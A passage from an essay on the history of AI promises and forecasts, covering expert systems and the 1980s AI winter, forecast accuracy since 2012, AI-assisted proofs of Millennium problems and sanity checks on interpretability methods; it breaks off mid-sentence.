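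Other companies followed. According to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser, by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

### Competing with Japan

In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored funding for AI, and American companies formed a research consortium called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

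DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It told Congress to expect direct military uses and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster hardware. This repeated the first-step fallacy with a much larger budget. A program that finds the edge of a road in good light may still fail in shadow, even on a faster computer.

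MCC paid for an even bolder project, Cyc. Its leader, Doug Lenat, thought expert systems were too narrow and wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that writing down this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh puts Lenat's resources at 400 researchers and more than $500 million. With that many researchers, the work should have taken five years.

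Feigenbaum's few hundred rules and Lenat's 2,000 years of work addressed different problems. A program can configure computers without knowing that water is wet or that people dislike waiting. But a customer who had heard that expert systems matched human experts might not realise how much of an expert's ordinary knowledge the program lacked.

### The warning of 1984

At the American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott chaired a panel he had assembled to discuss whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Pentagon's vehicles failed to roll, Japan's project made no progress, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for anything related to AI. He did not think this very likely, but said that some people called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear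 winter that scientists feared might follow a nuclear war.

The panellist Roger Schank of Yale University described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer told Schank that these systems held everything somebody knew and were just like a person. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer said, "No, but that's what expert systems are." Because of the name, he believed the work was finished. McDermott had warned in 1976 that a hopeful name could mislead a programmer in much the same way.

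The other story was about Schank himself. Ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could deliver in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought he might not manage in fifty. So in 1974 at least one prominent researcher was still promising results within ten years, and he seems to have believed he could deliver them.

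B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought the field's main mistake was its faith in simple designs. People saw a few systems work and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine. His account is evidence that the field had the kind of false understanding Yudkowsky later described, and that some researchers could see the problem at the time.

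The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would cost the field its money:

- Schank expected big companies to set up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book or two. The groups would produce little, and the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Pentagon.
- John McDermott, the designer of XCON, thought that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. As long as some systems helped, people would expect to be luckier next time.
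- Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought that the government would keep paying. Nearly every computing project he had seen at a naval procurement agency had run into trouble too, and enough had succeeded to keep the government interested.

An audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems besides XCON. John McDermott named several, but said he did not know how much their owners used them or what the systems saved.

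### Why most companies gave up

Schank's forecast was the most accurate. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade, the disaster Drew McDermott had imagined was "taking place just as described". DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders later moved the money to high-performance computing. Budget cuts under President Reagan had contributed. The expert-system companies found that their market could not last.

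The rule about the cabinet shows what went wrong. If the manufacturer releases a disk drive that sits on a desk and needs no cabinet slot, the rule still adds a useless cabinet to the order. An engineer can fix this rule in a minute by adding a condition, but she must then find every other rule that assumes drives go in cabinets and check that her change has not broken any rule that depended on the old behaviour. A company must repeat this work as its products change.

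Businesses that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. DEC could probably afford them. If its claim to have saved $40 million was accurate, it saved nearly $700,000 for each of those employees. But DuPont reportedly saved about $10 million from 100 systems, or $100,000 per system, which would not pay for even a small team to maintain each one. DEC's success with its XCON system was therefore a poor guide to what most buyers could expect.

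Cyc disappointed too, partly because its builders could not make so much knowledge consistent. Lenat's team moved to a private company in 1994 and kept adding to Cyc, which by Haigh's count has grown to 30 million rules.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which became a business at about the same time. A relational database stores information in tables and lets a user ask for, say, every customer in Leeds who owes more than £100, without telling the computer how to search. Both technologies began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, went from impressive prototypes to start-up companies with university connections, and won their inventors Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour. But database companies such as Oracle became enormous, and nobody speaks of a "database winter" the way they speak of an AI winter.

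Haigh attributes the difference to the skills customers needed in-house. I suspect the way each product grows also mattered. A shop can add 10,000 customers to a database without changing how it handles the existing ones, whereas adding one rule to an expert system can change the results of the old rules. Databases also need specialists, but not to rethink the system each time the facts change. If this is right, the trouble with expert systems was more that few customers could get the results XCON's owner got than that their makers had made bold promises.

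Haigh's own evidence suggests that "just as described" is a little too strong. DARPA's speech recognition work went well, and the vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon helped later projects. In 1988, a committee on computer science teaching named AI and robotics one of the subject's nine core areas. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The bust was mainly American and British, and it hurt companies and large government programmes more than university courses.

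### What happened to the name

AI lost prestige as well as money. Haigh counts no Turing Awards for AI from 1995 to 2010, and by 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s.

Drew McDermott had predicted that researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Even during the boom, some promoters had offered "expert systems" as a less controversial name than AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on AI as a brand, Haigh adds that researchers working on neural networks from the 1970s to the 1990s used labels such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning".

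Researchers on neural networks needed labels like these even before the bust, because the leaders of AI had defined the field as symbolic AI and left neural networks out. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success". Rich was right about the results so far, but they proved a poor reason for leaving out the method that later made AI famous. After the bust, the disgrace of the name "AI" may have given these researchers a further reason to keep their own labels.

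Researchers also became more cautious about predicting human-level AI, long before the bust. In 1977 John McCarthy said that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order, and between five and 500 years. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products. If so, researchers had learned from the failures of Simon's generation not to promise human-level AI, but some of them then promised too much about narrower products.

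A common complaint in the field is that people stop calling something AI once it works, which is known as the AI effect. Schank described something like it in 1984, though he blamed nobody outside the field. His new company sold educational software that used ideas from his research, and he said there was "no AI in the programs in any way". He added that the more his colleagues learned about making products, the more they realised that "our products look less and less like AI". Chandrasekaran said a useful system was 10% AI and 90% other things, and he thought AI might be better off if this work became a separate business. A 1984 Fortune article stated that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs.

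These remarks suggest that the AI effect has causes besides unfair critics. Often the product was mostly ordinary software. The field's aim also contributes, because if AI means getting computers to do what only people can do, a task stops counting as AI once a computer can do it.

AI's reputation may understate its achievements, because solved problems can stop being counted as AI. If researchers solve four of ten problems and everyone then classes those four as engineering, an observer who looks at AI will see six unsolved problems and may conclude that the field never delivers. Part of the record of failure that Yudkowsky starts from could have arisen this way. Relabelling does not explain Simon's failed chess prediction, though, since no computer was world champion in 1967.

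## Promises and forecasts since 2012, too high and too low

In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won a photo-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies quickly returned to neural networks, which Elaine Rich's textbook had dismissed in two sentences, and bold promises soon followed. Researchers have since collected thousands of forecasts from people with nothing to sell, and many of those forecasts were too low.

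### Four promises that fell short

| Speaker and date | Words | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and the MD Anderson cancer centre, October 2013 | A mission "aimed at ending cancer, starting with leukemia" | None | The hospital gave up after spending $62 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Software would be better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | American hospitals still had too few radiologists in 2025 |
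| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and opened a small service in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Over 80% at his own company in May 2026 |

IBM's program Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. MD Anderson, a hospital in Houston, planned to use it to read patients' records and suggest treatments for leukaemia. Auditors from the University of Texas found that the hospital had since changed its records system and that Watson did not work with the new one. They gave no opinion on how good the program was, but there is evidence about a related product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, and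 reported that IBM had trained the product on a small number of invented patients. So the technology was weak, and hospitals would have struggled to use even a good version. Quiz questions have short answers that someone has already written down, which is seldom true of a cancer patient's treatment.

Hinton's outer limit of ten years ended in November 2026. He was roughly right about some images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. His main mistake was about the rest of the job, because a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with last year's and talks to the surgeon. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. A hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would now be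 short of doctors. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

Musk was mostly wrong about the technology. In December 2015 he had already forecast "complete autonomy" within about two years. When Tesla finally opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee supervised from inside each car, and the company didn't begin giving some rides without one until January 2026. Yet Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, within Musk's later deadline. Its cars carried more sensors than Tesla's and relied on detailed maps of one area.

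Waymo then spread slowly. In 2018 it had announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars that could make a million trips a day. By February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, or some 6% of that daily figure. The forecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares the situation to a battery, which charges as the technology improves and discharges more slowly as companies deal with one city's regulations after another. (A superforecaster is someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.)

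Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude's share of the code it merged was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By that measure, even his own company was below 90% eight months after his later deadline, and he had said that AI might be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026. If this self-reported figure is right, he foresaw a very large change but was wrong by some months about when it would finish. Companies that adopted the tools later would have missed his date by more.

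### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median predictions with what happened. Six abilities had arrived earlier than the researchers expected, and six had arrived later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside their 90% ranges. The researchers expected the history essay in 2023, and Alexander also dates it to that year.

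Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine abilities arrived early and none late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

Some of the nine milestones had already been met before the survey. A program beat top poker players in 2019, for instance, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. They may have misread the question because they assumed nobody would ask about something already done. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that the judges ruled ChatGPT had met. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed.

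Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. Someone who says "about six years" in 2016 is predicting 2022, and if she says the same in 2022 she is predicting 2028. If the event happens in 2023, her first answer looks much better than her second, though she arrived at both the same way. The surveys partly support this, since the typical forecast moved three years later over the six years between them. Luck may therefore explain much of the good result of 2016.

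Mathematics was the great exception to that drift.

| Ability | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 |

The researchers moved both forecast dates more than 20 years earlier, but the new dates were still too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. By the autumn of 2026 AI systems were producing proofs difficult enough for any journal.

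### Tournaments before and after ChatGPT

The respondents to Grace's surveys were experts on AI but had no special skill at forecasting. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid for a contest among practised forecasters. They expected the best program to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. On a benchmark of undergraduate-level examinations they expected 57.1%, and the best program got 67.5%. Their forecast was too high for recognising pictures altered to fool a program, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

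A larger tournament covered more than test scores. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias. For each question, users had spread their probability over a range of possible values. If they had no bias, the true values should fall evenly across those ranges, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth.

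They did for all 69 questions together. But when Prieto separated the questions by type, the true benchmark scores tended to fall in the upper part of the ranges, so users had expected too little progress. They had expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were also slightly high, but chance could explain the difference.

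Prieto doubts that this is much evidence of AI's influence on the world. Some questions on computing power concerned a ranking of supercomputers that scientists use mostly for simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Overall, the forecasts were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible values, and nearly all the questions came due before people had spent much time with ChatGPT.

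Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey about 2025 with the actual results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were close on four, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises. Epoch AI guesses that respondents considered how hard those exercises were instead of extending the trend in the scores.

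A survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026 suggests that forecasts may also be too low. One question was about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection drawn from programming contests. In 2025 the best model had solved none of them without outside tools. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on scores published after the survey closed, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. That verdict is early, because the longer forecast has four years still to run and the benchmark's makers keep updating its problems, so later models may not face quite the same test.

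FrontierMath's hardest problems, called Tier 4, show how quickly benchmark scores can change. When Epoch AI released 50 of them in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that September, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

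The two percentages come from different sets of problems, but the corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on all of them would have meant about 9% on the rest. A forecaster who was right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025 could easily have been very wrong nine months later.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of fast progress

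In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Early in 2026 its writers graded their own predictions and found that the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, progress that takes twelve months in the story would take about eighteen and a half.

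*AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75%. Some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, which makes a ten-point gap hard to interpret. A forecast can also be too high even when progress is faster than most people expected. A reader who heard only that *AI 2027* was behind schedule might conclude that little had happened.

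In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI declared the goal met, by its own measurements, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

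Many supervisors would say the same of a human intern, so the help does not show that OpenAI failed. The problem is that OpenAI set the goal and also chose the definition, ran the tests and announced the result. Simon's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion was harder to reinterpret, because anyone could look up who the champion was.

### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

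In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, out of the hundreds left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester who keeps a website listing the problems, called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

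GPT-5 did well at the useful work of searching a century of mathematics for a forgotten paper. Weil's mistake was taking the label "open" to mean that no mathematician had an answer, much as Schank's property developer took "expert system" to mean a program that knew everything an expert did.

In May 2026, seven months after the retraction, OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. The result showed that it would have been a mistake to conclude from the retraction that such models could only look things up.

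### A theorem and the paper that came with it

OpenAI's next claim, published on 8 September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, was much larger. The company announced that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this was possible. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it, which is one of the versions the Institute's rules allow.

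About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together and produced a proof 88 hours after the first copies started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the method to two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows with unlimited speed out of infinitely many layers, but only with a force that was not smooth.

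GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts the code, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, and people need only confirm that it is the theorem they care about. This is far stronger evidence than Weil had in 2025, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

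They began with a simple case, the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, which claimed that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That is false, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1 while *p*(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct product, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the code, even though the proof they had asked ChatGPT to translate was wrong.

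The Lean code for Navier–Stokes similarly does not verify OpenAI's written paper. One step in the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives (a derivative measures how fast something changes, and can itself have a derivative). The closest step in the Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Another step limits the effect of pressure, and there the code and the paper differ in both the result and the reasoning.

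Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

By late 2026, the result looked sound, but the explanation of it had less support. In September, the physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Anyone who claims it must publish the solution and wait at least two years while other mathematicians examine it,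 according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

### The forecasts for the Millennium problems

Few people had expected this so soon. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 users was that an AI system would solve a Millennium problem on its own in December 2035. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so OpenAI's announcement did not resolve it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the experts surveyed gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

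Mathematicians had at least predicted the order correctly. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

Forecasters were less prepared for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In October 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, speculated that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters had put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

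Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed that the code proved the right statement, but that seems to have been out of date.

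On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. This claim is much less secure, because part of the computation it depends on was still unpublished when they announced it.

The people closest to these proofs have been open about how little they understand. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, and that his own summary of some parts might make no sense. In November five physicists approved OpenAI's proof of half of another Millennium problem, about the theory behind most of the forces in nature. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the proof's 1,147 written pages. Yudkowsky worries about people who conclude too early that they understand. Alpöge and the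 physicists had a strong temptation to do so, and Lean may have helped them resist it by letting them be confident that a theorem was true without persuading themselves that they had followed the argument.

### Test scores too low, deployment too high?

In these cases, forecasters expected too little of AI on benchmarks and mathematical problems, and too much of it on roads and in hospitals. One plausible reason is that a computer can check a contest answer or a Lean proof immediately, so a developer can let a model fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. A self-driving taxi company cannot let its cars fail repeatedly with passengers aboard, and it also has to deal with snow, insurers and city councils.

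But the cases do not establish the pattern, because the two kinds of error mostly come from different people. Musk, IBM and Amodei had products to sell, while the forecasts of test scores came from surveys and tournaments. Perhaps sellers promise too much and survey respondents expect too little, whatever the subject. Prieto's tournament avoids this problem because the same people answered both kinds of question, and there was still a difference. But he trusted the questions about the world outside the laboratory least.

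There are exceptions on both sides. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on a coding benchmark, and Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on altered pictures. OpenAI's own staff underestimated deployment. The company released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and staff were surprised when it reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months.

The choice of examples also makes the pattern look cleaner. People remember Musk's million robotaxis because they never arrived, and they cite FrontierMath because scores rose so quickly. Forecasts that were nearly right, such as a predicted gain of five points on a benchmark that rose by four, get little attention. A fair test would take a random sample of forecasts from people who had predicted both what a system would be able to do and how many people would be using it by a certain date.

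### What errors in both directions imply

Many forecasts from people with no financial motive to make bold ones were too low. If the wish to attract money fully explained why people misjudge AI, these forecasts should have been about right. Their errors make it more likely that people do not understand what makes AI advance. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, although he was trying to explain promises that were too high.

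But we need to know how sure the forecasters were, because wrong forecasts, like the wrong answers that students gave about evolution, do not show that people *think* they understand. The researchers of 2022 did badly by this standard, because eight abilities arrived at dates to which they had given less than a 10% chance. The superforecasters' single surprise proves little, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. And a 60% chance by 2040 allows for success in 2026.

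Some experts may have had hardly any belief about when AI would match people. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. Alexander concludes that many respondents made up an answer on the spot. Someone whose forecast moves by 77 years when the wording changes does not have a firm theory of how AI progresses, though they may still act on the number they gave.

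Yudkowsky also believes that people's false sense of understanding is unusually strong in AI. Alexander reports a relevant analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's users predicted better than a simple formula based on past frequencies, but their advantage on the 56 questions about AI was only about 70% as large as on all the questions together. AI may be harder to predict than elections or epidemics, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

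A forecast that is too late can also do harm, because people who expect a danger in 30 years may put off preparing for it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the research on AI safety, of letting such a forecast guide its grants. A 2020 report by one of its staff had put the median date for human-level AI about 30 years away. A researcher whose group had received its funding agreed that this was roughly Open Philanthropy's view at the time. But he replied that Open Philanthropy had also seen a real chance of human-level AI within two decades, and had put a great deal of effort into preparing for that case.

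## Whether the people who build AI understand it

Herbert Simon's predictions about AI didn't come true by the dates he gave, but his team had written every rule in its chess program and could explain why the program chose a move. The developers of a large language model can't explain its output this way, because training produced its rules.

### What the training code leaves out

Before training, developers choose the architecture (the number of units and how they connect), the data and the objective. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as accuracy in predicting the next word. The training program then sets the weights.

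A program with only two weights shows why someone can know all this and still not know what the program has learned. The program has to work out the prices of an apple and a pear from a greengrocer's receipts, each of which gives the number of apples, the number of pears and the total in pence.

```
a = random number      (price of an apple)
p = random number      (price of a pear)
repeat 1,000 times, for each receipt
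    error = total - (a × apples + p × pears)
    a = a + 0.01 × error × apples
    p = p + 0.01 × error × pears
```

Suppose every customer bought as many apples as pears. One of each cost 100 pence, two of each cost 200 and three of each cost 300. Every correction then changes both prices by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If the program starts with 10 pence for an apple and 50 for a pear, it ends with 30 and 70, but if it starts with 60 and 20, it ends with 70 and 30. Both answers fit every receipt, but for a customer buying one apple and three pears, the first predicts a total of 240 pence and the second 160.

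Anyone can read the program's six lines, but none of them contains the price of an apple. What the program learned is in its weights, which are easy to interpret when there are only two and each has a label. A large language model has billions of weights with no labels, and most of them matter only in combination with many others.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues produced a similar contrast with real networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They trained the same design twice, once on correctly labelled pictures and once after shuffling the labels, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7. The second network memorised its training pictures and gave the label it had been taught for over 95% of them, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. Nobody could have told from the code and the training score alone whether the network had learned to recognise anything.

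### What developers admit

Developers say openly that they don't understand their models. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are right to be alarmed by this. A programmer put in the feature that lets a food delivery app's customers tip the driver, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. Amodei compares developers to gardeners, who can choose a plant's species and put up a trellis but can't predict the exact shape the plant will take.

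He overstates the case when he calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971.

Amodei also had reasons to stress the problem. His company, Anthropic, invests heavily in interpretability (research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings) and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. He used the essay to argue for limits on selling chips to China, too. But his admission is probably sincere, because a company that understood its models would have much more to gain by saying so.

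His essay describes what researchers had found by then. In networks for images, they identified units that responded to cars, and saw that these units checked for wheels underneath. In language models, most units responded to a jumble of unrelated words. Researchers partly untangled the jumble with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers inside the first as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

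*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of numbers the model holds at one point in its computation, each *d* is a dictionary entry, or "feature", and nearly all the *z*'s are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature in a Claude model responded to genres of music that express discontent. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

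Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so by his estimate Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

After admitting how little developers knew, he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would be a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. Neither deadline has passed, but his forecast about computer code a month earlier was too optimistic.

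### Explanations that fit an untrained network

Convincing explanations have fooled experts before, so a feature with a clear label may not be a real discovery about the model. In the 2010s, researchers often explained an image network's answer with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. To test several methods of making these maps, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases everything the network has learned, so a map that explained its reasoning should change completely.

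Maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Given a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the method still neatly outlined the bird when the network could no longer recognise anything. A simple edge-tracing program that used no network made very similar pictures. Researchers had trusted the maps partly because they highlighted what a person would look at. Two other methods passed the test.

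*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this result. It used images containing two objects, and trained some networks to name one object and some the other. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted whichever object the network was trained to name. The original images may therefore have been a poor test of the method, although the principle behind the test still holds. The 2021 paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

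Researchers have since applied the same principle to language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature the autoencoders found, and the researchers scored each description by how well it picked out the words that activated the feature. In many cases the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'.

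This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, whether or not the network has learned anything. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. The standard score did not measure this effect of training.

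Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They kept those parts at or near their random starting values and compared the results with fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Can a description of a feature predict when it responds? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
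| Do a few features pick out a known concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can researchers change one fact by editing features? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder reproduced the data fairly well but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%.

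These experiments used fairly small models, and the partly random autoencoders still learned something, so sparse autoencoders may well find real structure, but the scores can't show that they do. Anthropic's count of 30 million features therefore doesn't mean it had identified 30 million of the model's own concepts. Korznikov et al. and Heap et al. recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on randomised versions. The last row of the table suggests that even changing the model's behaviour proves little without such a comparison.

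### From spider to eight

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a method that they tested mainly by intervening in the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, called it the Jacobian lens. It works as follows:

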